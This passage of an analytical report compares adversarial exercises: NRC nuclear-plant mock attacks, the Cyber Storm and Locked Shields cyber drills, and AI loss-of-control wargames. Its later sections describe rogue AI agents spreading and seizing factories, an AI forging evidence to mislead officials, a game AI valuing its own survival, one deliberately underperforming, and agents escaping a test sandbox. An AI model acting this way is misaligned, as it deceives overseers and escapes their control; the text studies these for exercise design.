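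The third remedy is to separate the test from the training. The red cell fights Blue's staff in a simulation that can run as long as needed because no troops are waiting on it. The paratroopers land on their scheduled night against a scripted enemy, as if the fleet had survived. An evaluator can then use the simulation, as far as it is sound, to judge whether the concept worked against a thinking opponent, and the landing to judge whether the crews can carry one out. The landing goes ahead whoever wins the simulation, so nobody has a reason to change the simulation's result.

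This would have required more people, and the command already had too few to staff the night shift. It would also have given up something Congress had asked for, since a test run only on computers misses the breakdowns and delays of real ships and aircraft. Kernan still seems to have come to accept much of the idea. Asked whether there would be another chance to try the concepts with more free play, he said yes, "to a degree", and that he would prefer to do much of this work in simulation, where it would not waste the troops' time.

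## Mock attacks on US nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US civilian nuclear plants, sets limits on the red cell before an exercise begins, whereas control staff in Millennium Challenge kept adding them during play. In the NRC's "force-on-force" inspections, a trained red cell tries to reach a power plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying it, while the plant's armed guards try to stop the attack. The NRC has run these inspections since 1991, and a 2005 law requires one at every plant at least once every three years, so the programme has produced a long series of results.

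### The design basis threat

The red cell may be no stronger than the "design basis threat", which the Congressional Research Service (2012) describes as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. It covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. In 2007, after Congress listed what the NRC should consider, the agency revised the threat so that attackers could work in several teams and enter at more than one point.

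The cap adds a condition to the formula for free play:

*b*(*t*) = *P*(*G*, *H*(*t*)), where *b*(*t*) must belong to *A*

In a mock attack, the red cell can make only the moves that the design basis threat allows. Organisers can improve the red cell's judgement, but this doesn't give it more moves to choose from.

The NRC gives its attackers a lot of help with *P*. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the format in use up to 2025. Inspectors first toured the site, learned how many guards it had and where they would stand, and used a model of the plant to talk through attacks. They also read the plant's security procedures and earlier inspection reports. They then wrote two attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

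Volume V tried to keep this kind of information from its red cell. The NRC gives it to the people who plan the attack, so a plant that wins has beaten an opponent who knew its defences. Such an opponent is close to the kind of adversary missing from Jackson and McKay's reliability estimates. But much of the adaptation happens before the exercise starts, because the red cell carries out a plan that the inspectors have written. The NRC does not publish the procedure that would show how far the red cell may depart from that plan once the guards respond.

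During a mock attack, the plant has two guard forces. One protects the site as usual and takes no part in the exercise, while the other fights the red cell. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live fire, and the equipment registers most hits without anyone having to judge them. Controllers therefore have less room to overrule an awkward result than the staff who decided how many ships Van Riper had sunk, but they still have to rule on anything the lasers cannot simulate, such as explosives.

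### What counts as failure

The attackers aim at a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool. The NRC has used four categories to classify the results of these exercises.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's approved strategy properly | 30 |
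| Marginal | The guards saved the complete target set, but the attackers reached part of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the strategy | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much for a ruling | 0 |

The latest published figures, which the NRC (2026) sent to Congress in June, come from 17 inspections at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. Each inspection should have included two exercises, but bad weather stopped two of the 36 and a lapse in federal funding stopped another. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year.

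The NRC may rate an exercise indeterminate rather than effective even when the guards stop the attackers, if they do so in a way that the plant's strategy did not anticipate or that conflicts with their training. The head of IT at the water utility had a similar problem when she unplugged the plant instead of closing an account. The NRC's reasoning is fair, because it has approved a written strategy and one shift's improvisation is weak evidence of what the next shift would do. But defenders who face an adaptive adversary will need to improvise, and this scoring gives them no credit for doing it well.

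According to the NRC (2013), inspectors who find a deficiency stay on site until the plant has put temporary protection in place. The agency then reviews the permanent repair and may issue a violation. It publishes no details that could help a real attacker. All eight ineffective exercises led to "green" findings, the lowest of four levels of significance. A weakness that the plant covers the same day is much less dangerous than one nobody has found, but the rating still sounds lenient for a simulated attack that the guards failed to handle properly.

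### A plant that knows the attack is coming

Edwin Lyman (2026) recalls a much worse record in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has followed the programme since before 2001. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests.

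As with TOPOFF 2, advance notice is a reason to discount the successes but not the failures. The 27 failures are therefore strong evidence that the plants were weak, while the 30 effective exercises of 2025 are weaker evidence of how an ordinary shift would cope.

The NRC does not tell the public when or where it will hold an inspection, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The plant must know in advance because it has to call in a second guard force and receive the inspectors who plan the attack. An unannounced attack would also send the mock attackers towards guards with loaded weapons. The secrecy therefore protects the exercise from outsiders but does little to surprise the defenders.

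Lyman agrees that plants have improved a great deal since the 1990s, but estimates that 5 to 10 per cent still fail each year. In a year with 18 inspections, one or two failures would be 6 to 11 per cent, which roughly matches his estimate. But the NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024, so his range is a little high as an average.

### Who supplies the attackers

The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says that before September 2001 plant operators assembled the mock attackers, often from security officers, but Lyman writes that the NRC provided them. If the fact sheet is right, nearly half the plants lost to teams the industry had assembled.

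The NRC later required a standing team, the Composite Adversary Force, trained to NRC standards in tactics, planning and the use of the simulation equipment. The industry hired the team, and the security company G4S managed it while also guarding a number of nuclear plants. G4S therefore had a commercial reason to want some of the defenders to win. The NRC acknowledged "a perceived conflict of interest". It required the company to keep the attackers' work separate from the guards' and barred team members from attacking the site where they normally worked.

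The second rule spares people from embarrassing their own colleagues, but the company still has an interest in the result, because G4S guards might be defending the site. The special-operations advisers were a better safeguard, because they assessed the attackers' performance independently and could notice if a team was not trying very hard.

### Plants take over their own tests

In 2026 the NRC decided to hand much of this work to the plants. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, its executive director for operations, Michael King (2026), proposed letting plants write their own attack scenarios. The NRC would still choose the target set, the line of attack and the attackers' attributes, and would have to approve the scenarios. King also wanted the NRC to stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective and to stop treating an ineffective exercise as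 a finding in itself. He estimated that inspectors would spend 144 hours on an inspection if the plant wrote both scenarios, 208 if the NRC did, and about 393 under the existing procedure.

King wanted to keep two exercises in each inspection because one may end quickly or test only a single line of attack. The commissioners disagreed, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded their decision in April. For the three years to 2028, the NRC will run one exercise at each plant and inspect another that the plant runs. After that, it will observe one plant-run exercise, and it expects to stop providing the laser equipment and the mock attackers. NRC staff have until June 2028 to explain how the change will work.

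Lyman points out that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had asked for almost the same arrangement before September 2001. David Orrik, who led the tests in the 1990s, called that proposal a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry could afford. Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling in the Bangor Daily News (2026). He also considers the new decision legally dubious. The 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include mock attacks, and to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence their results.

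The NRC defends the overhaul partly on grounds of realism. Jeremy Groom, who runs its reactor office, said of the plants, "They know their facilities better than we do" (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). He added that the NRC would still pick the target and that dropping the labels would end a win-or-lose mentality. According to Oil & Gas 360, the agency also argues that a training-focused programme greatly reduces concern about conflicts of interest.

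This argument has some merit, since a plant has less reason to arrange an easy attack if nothing depends on winning. But the people best placed to find a weakness would also have to pay to fix it. If the exercises become training, somebody else has to run the test that Congress asked for. King notes that the annual report would no longer contain formal results, so Congress could not compare 2029 with 2025.

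A hypothetical example shows why the attackers' independence matters. A plant has a weakness that lets the attackers win one in five exercises written by the NRC. When the plant writes the attack itself, it avoids the weakness, perhaps unintentionally, and loses only one in twenty.

| Period | What the NRC sees in three years | Chance of at least one defeat (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2025 | Two exercises run by the NRC | 36% |
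| 2026 to 2028 | One run by the NRC and one by the plant | 24% |
| After 2028 | One run by the plant | 5% |

Plants also hold their own exercise every year. If their mock attackers tried as hard as the NRC's do, three annual exercises would reveal the weakness 49 per cent of the time, more often than the old inspections did. The new arrangement could therefore work better than the old one, but only at plants that seriously try to defeat their own defences.

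### A second cap, and threats outside the first

King told the commissioners that staff would also limit how much of the design basis threat a single exercise can use. The industry is developing a method, modelled on one at the Department of Energy, that scores each scenario and sets a maximum. King wants attacks to remain hard but reasonable for a private security force to face. He concedes that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat.

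Suppose the threat has ten attributes and the maximum score allows any four at once. The planners can still choose among 210 combinations of four, so the guards can't predict which one they will face. But however many exercises the plant runs under this limit, none will reveal a weakness that takes five attributes to exploit.

Other attacks fall outside the design basis threat. Lyman writes that the NRC has never required plants to defend themselves against attack by aircraft or drones. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports of unexplained drones over or near nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026. Five of the drones came within 100 feet of a reactor in Louisiana. The reports don't show that anyone intended harm, but a force-on-force inspection limited to a ground assault could not show what would happen in a drone attack.

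The NRC says it reassesses the threat periodically. At a public meeting described in NEPM's *In Plymouth visit, feds field questions on Pilgrim nuclear plant inspections* (2026), an official said the agency works with intelligence services, the military and the Department of Homeland Security to track changes in what adversaries can do. In a press release about proposed new rules, NRC chairman Ho Nieh agrees that the current security rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The proposals are meant to focus on credible risks and reduce the burden on plants. Lyman objects that they would also change what counts as sabotage. An attack that caused a meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would not qualify, because the expected radiation doses to the public would be within acceptable limits. A plant could then meet the standard without its guards getting any better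 at stopping an attack.

The design basis threat is partly a forecast and partly a limit on what a private company must be able to stop by itself. Setting such a limit is reasonable, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Suppose a plant stops 90 per cent of attacks within the limit, and nobody knows how it would do against stronger ones. If one attack in ten exceeds the limit, the plant stops between 81 and 91 per cent of all attacks. If half of them do, the range is 45 to 95 per cent. Further exercises under the same limit can make the 90 per cent figure more precise, but they cannot narrow either range by much.

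### What would cap an AI system

When the attacker is a misaligned AI system, the share of attacks above the cap is hard even to guess. Intelligence services can estimate how many people an armed group could gather and which weapons it could buy, and both change fairly slowly, but an AI system's abilities may change whenever its developer releases a new version.

Suppose the water utility uses an AI system to schedule maintenance and wants to rehearse for the possibility that the system is misaligned. The planners could base the red cell's abilities on tests of the system, but the results are better used as a minimum than as a maximum. A system that fails to trick the help desk in a test might still succeed with different instructions or tools, or on another attempt.

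The planners could instead limit the red cell's access, which the utility controls. The red cell would start with the maintenance system's account and network connections, and could use them as cleverly as it liked. Access is easier to define than ability, and the utility can check it. The limit should apply only to the access the red cell starts with, though. If the rules forbid the red cell to obtain another password, the exercise assumes that the maintenance system could not obtain one, and whether it could is one of the things the utility most needs to find out.

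To allow for growing abilities, the planners could make the red cell stronger than the present system by adding human experts or giving it the utility's security plans, much as the NRC's inspectors read a plant's procedures before a mock attack. The result would still need an expiry date. If a system's ability doubles every *d* months and the red cell is *m* times as capable as today's system, the cap lasts for *d* × log₂ *m* months. With a doubling time of six months, a red cell four times as capable would be out of date after a year. To cover the three years between inspections, it would have to be 64 times as capable. Ability isn't a single number, and nobody knows how to build a red cell to that specification, so it would be more practical to repeat the exercise whenever a new version does noticeably better in tests.

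Someone also has to decide how strong the red cell should be. The developer knows the system best, just as plant operators know their buildings, but it would also lose the most if the exercise went badly. King's proposal for the plants suggests one way to divide the work. An outside body could choose the target and the red cell's starting access and abilities, and the developer could help write the rest of the scenario, subject to that body's approval.

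## Cyber Storm and Locked Shields: scripted and live cyber exercises

The NRC judges each nuclear plant separately, so inspectors can plan a different attack for each one. Organisers who exercise many organisations at once have to decide whether all of them should face the same attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now runs Cyber Storm, a series that began in 2006. Planners write the attack beforehand, and control staff describe it to the players. In Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run since 2010, a live red cell breaks into computers set up for the exercise.

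CISA has scheduled the tenth Cyber Storm for autumn 2026, so the latest published results are in its *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). The figures for Locked Shields come mainly from CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

| | Cyber Storm IX, April 2024 | Locked Shields, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Three days | Two days |
| People | More than 2,200, from over 200 organisations | More than 4,000, from 41 nations |
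| Who defends | Each organisation, from its own offices | 16 multinational teams |
| What the attacker touches | Nothing | A simulated national network |
| Who chooses the attacker's moves | Planners, before play | A red cell with a list of objectives |
| Result | Eight general findings | Points and a ranking |

### An attack made of messages

Cyber Storm "never touches live systems", according to a CISA announcement in HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. Players stay at their normal desks, and a control cell at CISA's headquarters in Virginia sends them injects. If the water utility took part, a controller might email the head of IT an invented page of login records showing a new administrator account. The account would exist only in the email, so the exercise would not show whether she would have noticed it without help.

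The 2024 scenario involved the cloud, the computers that organisations rent from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A fictitious group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services to install a rootkit, software that gives an intruder hidden control. Food companies suffered most. Deliveries to shops slowed and grocers could not take payments. Control staff posted updates on imitation news and social-media pages.

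CISA followed HSEEP, and planning took about 18 months. Lead planners from the participating organisations helped define the "desired conditions and outcomes" for their own organisations. About 250 people attended the MSEL meeting, in person or online, four months before play. A company's own planner therefore has a say in what the attacker achieves against that company, much as nuclear plants will soon write their own mock attacks. This influence matters less in Cyber Storm than at nuclear plants because CISA does not rate the companies.

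Some participants had few applications open to the internet, so the NS9 Snakes' usual way in would not have worked. For these organisations, the attackers used deceptive emails or infected a website that staff were likely to visit. This change was part of the scenario rather than an adaptation to anything the players did. It gave everyone an intruder to deal with, but it also meant that better security changed how an organisation was attacked without improving its result.

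### What Cyber Storm IX found

Most of CISA's eight findings concern communication and reporting. Some organisations discovered that their main means of communication did not work during the incident and that they had no documented backup. Others did not know whom to contact outside the organisation. State governments complained of having to report the same attack several times, for example to the Treasury if it hit their tax department and to the Department of Health and Human Services if it hit their health agency. Players who reported an incident received no response.

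CISA and its partners scored the incident as "High", but a group of agencies convened by the National Security Council thought an attack of this size should realistically have been "Severe". Some federal agencies lacked the staff to contribute to the score. The exercise also ended before players could see the full activation of the group that would have coordinated the federal response.

As with the overloaded telephones in TOPOFF 2, the script does little to weaken most of these findings, because the contact lists and reporting rules are real. The lack of response to players' incident reports is weaker evidence, since CISA says a shortage of resources limited the part of the exercise that involved reporting to the FBI. Agencies may respond faster in a real attack, though they may also be busier.

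CISA's conclusion about the cloud companies is less certain, because the low number of calls they received has several possible explanations. Their employees sat in the SimCell to help customers and received far fewer calls than they had expected. CISA takes this as a sign that organisations are slow to contact their cloud provider during an attack. But it also notes that some players had not discovered the cloud problem by the end of the exercise, some may not have needed help, and many buy cloud services through a reseller, which they would have called first.

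The exercise could not show how many of the 200 organisations would have kept the NS9 Snakes out, because the planners had scripted the group's successful break-in. CISA (2022) also counted about 200 organisations in the previous edition, in March 2022, so Cyber Storm has twice brought together many organisations without directly testing their defences.

### A network built for the attack

Locked Shields takes place on an isolated network. In *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022), who have helped to organise it, describe how the defending teams go to the aid of Berylia, a fictional island state under attack from its neighbour Crimsonia. Each team receives its own network with the same layout, and a separate group of organisers builds and runs the underlying equipment. By 2018 each of 22 teams looked after 140 machines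 with 1,425 monitored services, according to Pihelgas's *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (2020). The 2026 network included power grids, 5G, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system.

The red cell can break these machines because nobody depends on them. If it attacks the election system and the weakness is still there, the attack works, so no controller has to estimate whether it would have. In *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, a master's thesis on the 2024 edition, Tammsoo (2026) explains that organisers use event logs to determine whether automated attacks succeeded. The machines must stay isolated, however. In July 2026, isolation failed in another test, and AI agents reached Hugging Face from it.

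An artificial network also lacks real employees. In Locked Shields, a group of organisers plays the office workers, and the red cell may ask one of them to open an infected file. For simplicity, the scenario assumes that the worker has been tricked. An intruder at the water utility would have to persuade somebody first, and might fail or give himself away while trying. Locked Shields leaves out that step, so this part of the live attack starts with a scripted event.

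### Points for keeping the lights on

Defenders could protect every machine by switching it off, so the organisers make keeping services running worth as many points as resisting attacks. A program regularly checks whether each service responds. People playing ordinary users also try the services, since a team could set up a dummy that passes the automated check but is useless to users. Since 2021 the penalty for lost uptime has followed an S-shaped curve. The penalty is small for a short interruption, then grows quickly, and levels off once the service is so unreliable that users have given up on it.

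The red cell usually steals or alters information first and leaves attacks that shut services down until the final stages. Mäses and colleagues conclude that lost uptime usually results from overprotective defenders. The head of IT who unplugged the water plant faced the same choice between protecting a system and keeping it running. Keeping to this usual order of attack also makes the red cell more predictable than a real attacker, at least for teams that have played before.

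Between 25 and 35 per cent of the score comes from non-technical work, including situation reports and the legal and media tasks, which arrive as injects. Lawyers might have to advise on a response to an attack on critical infrastructure, while press officers handle social media and sometimes give live interviews. Human graders mark the answers from 0 to 12.

These tasks are hard to combine with free play on the network. Mäses and colleagues say it is much easier to write tasks on a shared theme than to connect them in a meaningful way. For example, an inject might ask a press officer to explain a power cut to the public while the team's engineers are still keeping the grid running. Organisers could wait until the power fails on the exercise network, but then a team that prevented a power cut would never get the question and could not be compared with the other teams on it.

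### Institutions and engineers

The two formats exercise different skills. Cyber Storm involves lawyers, press officers and senior managers as well as technical staff, and they deal with many of the agencies and companies they would need in a real attack. A participating utility could discover that it has no working phone number for its regulator. It would be much less likely to discover this in Locked Shields, because its staff would join a temporary team defending an imaginary country and send their reports to the organisers.

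Locked Shields offers practice in technical defence under pressure. Kasak (2024), in slides about the 2013 exercise, says that defenders cannot get similar experience in their everyday work because the exercise involves so many events and so much stress. Teamwork matters too, but mostly within each team. Tammsoo interviewed members of four of the 18 teams that took part in 2024 and found that successful teams automated routine work and coordinated well internally, while communication bottlenecks held others back. The sample is small and may give too favourable a picture, because it includes only teams that agreed to be interviewed.

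Locked Shields does include some coordination between teams. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2024 demonstrated the real power of cooperative defence* (2024) reports that teams have to cooperate on connected services such as power distribution, and that in 2024 they also shared information across the whole exercise. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) reports that the organisers redesigned the scoring that year to reward collaboration. But sharing is unusually valuable when every team has the same network and faces much the same attacks, because one team's repair will often work for all of them. A water utility and a hospital with different software would benefit less from exchanging repairs.

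### How equal the attacks have to be

The joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first of 16 in 2026, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Such a ranking means little unless the teams faced attacks of similar number and difficulty. Members of the red cell therefore work from a list of objectives. Before the exercise, they attend workshops to even out their skills and synchronise their attacks. They combine manual attacks with automated tools, which treat every network the same way. If something still goes wrong, such as a fault in the shared equipment that makes one team lose points, control staff can award a special bonus.

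Even so, Mäses and colleagues write that treating all teams equally is impossible. Some attackers are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks, and some objectives take much more effort than others.

The scale of the exercise also favours attacks prepared in advance. If the 8,000 attacks in 2026 were divided evenly, each team faced about 500 in two days. With eight hours of play a day, that is roughly one every two minutes, which leaves little time to study a particular team. The University of Tartu (2026) reports that the organisers held a preliminary run with 16 teams in March. Dynatrace (2026) puts the number of attacks in that run at about 6,000, so much of the material was probably ready a month before the main event.

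In the notation used earlier, the red cell's move against team *i* is roughly:

*b*ᵢ(*t*) = *P*(*o*(*t*), *H*ᵢ(*t*))

Here *o*(*t*) is the current objective, which is the same for every team, and *H*ᵢ(*t*) is what has happened so far on team *i*'s network. The red cell can adapt its methods, but has much less freedom to change its targets and timing. For example, an attacker who has to get into the election system can try another method if the first one fails, but cannot readily switch to a badly defended mail server. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the organisers enforce these limits.

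The CyberForce Competition, a US Department of Energy contest for college students, had no such limits before 2018. Phan (2020), of Sandia National Laboratories, recalls that the organisers simply put the attackers and defenders together. The attackers concentrated on the teams that were easiest to hack, which Phan compares to "beating a dead horse". In December 2018 the organisers began planting weaknesses in the networks beforehand, and a year later the attackers shared a collection of ready-made attacks. The aim at Phan's site was "a fair red team experience". This was sensible for a student contest, because a team that loses everything early has nothing left to practise on, and the strongest teams need attackers too. However, the attackers had behaved more like real criminals before the changes, since criminals also prefer easy victims.

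### Two teams under three kinds of attack

An invented example shows how much the choice of attacks can affect a ranking. Two teams, North and South, each defend email, power controls and an election website. North stops 80 per cent of attacks on every service. South stops more of the attacks on email and power controls, 95 per cent, but only 60 per cent of those on the website.

The red cell has 60 attacks to make. It can divide them equally, with ten on each service of each team, or it can make five on each service and use the results to direct the other 30. It might then aim 15 at each team's weakest service, or all 30 at the weakest service it has found on either team, which is South's website. The table gives the average number of successful attacks, assuming that the red cell identifies the weak service correctly and neither team improves during play.

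| How the red cell attacks | Successes against North | Successes against South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6 | 5 | South |
| Following success within each team | 6 | 8.5 | North |
| Following success across both teams | 3 | 14.5 | North |

South wins under equal attacks because its two strong services make up for its weak website. When the red cell can choose its targets, those strengths hardly count and South loses. North does better in the last row only because the red cell left it alone. Judging by the scores of 3 and 14.5, South is almost five times as bad, but it is better at defending two of the three services.

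Both rankings are valid. Equal attacks measure how well each team defends a fixed mix of services, which is a fair basis for a contest. The second row is more useful to a country that wants to know how South would fare against a determined enemy, because that enemy would look for the website and keep attacking it. South might repair the website after the third break-in, and the red cell would then have to look elsewhere. An evaluator could learn a good deal about South from how quickly that happens, but a timetable that moves every team on to the next objective may cut it short.

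Organisers could keep free play and compare the proportion of attacks that succeed against each service instead of the total. This corrects for the unequal numbers, but it leaves little evidence about the services that the red cell rarely attacks. With only five attacks on email, South has a 77 per cent chance of stopping them all (0.95⁵) and North has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). If both do, the evaluator cannot tell which team defends email better.

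Participants partly decide how much the ranking matters. In 2021 the organisers of Locked Shields tried to give teams individual feedback without publishing a general ranking, but most teams posted their scores in the shared chat. A year later one participant complained that "this is supposed to be a training exercise, not a game to be scored". Both reactions are understandable, since teams want to know how they compare and what to fix when they get home.

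A two-day exercise could use both approaches. On the first day the red cell could attack every team in the same way, and the organisers could publish the scores. On the second it could attack each team's weakest point and report the results only to that team. In the example, South would win the first day, with 2.5 successful attacks against it and 3 against North, and would learn about the weakness in its website on the second. Luck would affect the ranking more, because the ranking would depend on half as many attacks. Some teams would face better attackers than others on the second day, but this would no longer affect the ranking.

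## AI crisis exercises with a scripted or human-played AI

In Locked Shields, most attacks succeed or fail on working machines. Planners of exercises on losing control of AI usually have to guess whether the AI's actions would succeed, because they imagine systems more capable than today's. The best-documented exercises of this kind are tabletop discussions in which either the planners script the AI's actions beforehand or a participant plays the AI.

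The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which a model departs from its authorised limits and its human operators can no longer prevent or contain the results. The institute, a think tank, has run a short simulation. Two other organisations have repeated their exercises many times. RAND, a research organisation that works largely on public policy, runs Robot Insurgency, which uses a scripted AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise in which a person can play the AI.

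| | Robot Insurgency | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | Four hours |
| People | 10 to 16 | 8 to 14 |
| Runs reported | Four | More than 30 |
| Time between turns in the scenario | One week | A few months |
| Who chooses the AI's moves | The planners, before play | A participant, during play |
| The AI's aims | Unknown to the players | Drawn by dice in at least one run |

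### A cyberattack on Los Angeles in two turns

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The exercise is part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but one common version is an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios.

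The participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert tells them that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice to the president.

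The second turn takes place a week later. The expert reports that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The participants advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them what they now think of their first decisions.

The AI does not react to any of this. Smith and colleagues call the scenario "predeveloped", and all four groups received the same one, apart from small changes between runs. They mention a facilitator, experts and notetakers, but nobody who plays the AI, and they describe no way for a decision in the first turn to change the second. In the earlier notation, this is a two-entry script, *b*(*t*) = *S*(*t*). A group that spends the first turn isolating data centres is still told in the second that the agents have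 spread.

RAND accepted the limits of an exercise without an AI player because adding one would have required rules, briefing and time. It wanted an exercise that needs no preparation and that it could repeat with many kinds of people, since nobody knows which expertise an AI crisis would call for.

The fixed second turn also limits the discussion at the end. A group that had prepared for war with China can see that it misjudged who was responsible, but not what the agents would have done during a week in which the two governments were threatening each other. The group can therefore assess its regret but not its policy regret, which would account for how the agents responded to its choices.

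### What the groups asked for

All four groups argued about who had carried out the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They therefore asked for a faster way to identify an attack's source. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

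This is good evidence that attribution would matter to such a committee, but weaker evidence that faster attribution would lead to the right decision, because the script supplies the true answer in the second turn. An AI system could try to gain time by supplying a false answer.

Suppose officials initially think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack, and investigators then find Chinese code in it. They would find such code 80 per cent of the time if China was responsible, and 10 per cent of the time if the culprit was an AI with no interest in framing anyone. The chance that China did it therefore rises to 89 per cent. But if a rogue AI would plant such code 80 per cent of the time, the discovery doesn't help distinguish between the two, and the chance should stay at 50 per cent. Officials who had not considered this would still believe the 89 per cent figure, and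 a faster investigation would only lead them to make that mistake sooner.

Every group faced the same events, so differences between the groups' discussions have little to do with the adversary. In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down vulnerable systems selectively, doubted that the government could do it, and looked for ways to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed how the public would react and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

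All four groups recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks. A person playing the AI could have shown the other three groups the problem by forging a message from Beijing. Now that one group has identified the problem, a planner could also add the forged message to the next version of the script.

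The participants' backgrounds are a reason for caution. Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. The third group had one official among its 12 members, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. When participants say that the United States has no plan for such an attack, the fourth group's statements are stronger evidence than the third's.

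RAND had also chosen many of the participants for their knowledge of AI policy, and the exercise was part of a series about AGI, so they probably suspected an AI sooner than a real committee would. Rescuers in the Seattle exercise similarly knew too early that the bomb was radioactive.

Smith and colleagues describe their findings as an initial view. They say the list of capabilities is not exhaustive, and they plan to collect many more runs before judging which policies are best. In later versions, they may give participants a tool for rapid attribution, or a country with better-protected infrastructure, to see whether the decisions change. That would be a useful comparison of how people decide, but it would not show whether the tool works, since the planners would also write what the tool reports.

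### Rolling dice for the AI's values

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. The project's exercise opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they regard it as the last moment in the scenario that is close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures.

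*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for a developer, lists roles such as the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session from the AI player's perspective. The dozen or so participants include a president, a chief of staff and one man who represents the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, so a four-hour exercise has time for at most eight rounds.

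Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. He then pursued those values as he saw fit, while his character became more capable each round at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

The exercise is therefore a mixture of script and free play. Like an NRC mock attack, it caps the adversary's moves, but here the cap, *A*(*t*), grows each round:

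*b*(*t*) = *P*(*G*, *H*(*t*)), where *b*(*t*) must belong to *A*(*t*)

The dice set the goal *G*, the player supplies the judgement *P*, and the forecast sets *A*(*t*). Players can still disrupt the forecast. In one run, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power.

The other players may not know the result of the dice roll. According to one second-hand account, an American AI was on the humans' side but kept announcing that it was deliberately performing below its abilities. Its own side was horrified and took this as proof that it was misaligned. The AI's player later explained that it had been trying to slow things down for everyone's benefit. A planner could script a friendly AI or a hostile one, but would be less likely to think of a friendly AI that looks hostile.

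A facilitator from the project guides play. The organisers' public description omits the rules for deciding which moves succeed, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of a result came from the players and how much from the facilitator. A reader who replied to the appeal for a developer complained of "precious little mechanical information". The organisers of the *AGIxAnimals wargame* ran the original unchanged to learn how it worked before adapting the format for people working on animal welfare.

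### What more than 30 runs can show

The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cyberattacks always occur. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. In some runs, governments react too slowly and lose power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others.

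The organisers do not say how often each ending occurs, and the frequencies would be hard to interpret because they depend on the dice. Suppose a run ends in disaster 10 per cent of the time with an aligned AI (one that shares its developers' aims) and 60 per cent of the time with a misaligned one.

| Faces of the die that make the AI misaligned | Runs that end in disaster |
|---|---|
| One of six | 18% |
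| Three of six | 35% |
| Five of six | 52% |

The organisers could raise the total from 18 to 52 per cent by relabelling the die. The two separate figures of 10 and 60 per cent would be more informative because they describe what happened once the AI's values were settled, although they too would depend on the facilitator's rulings.

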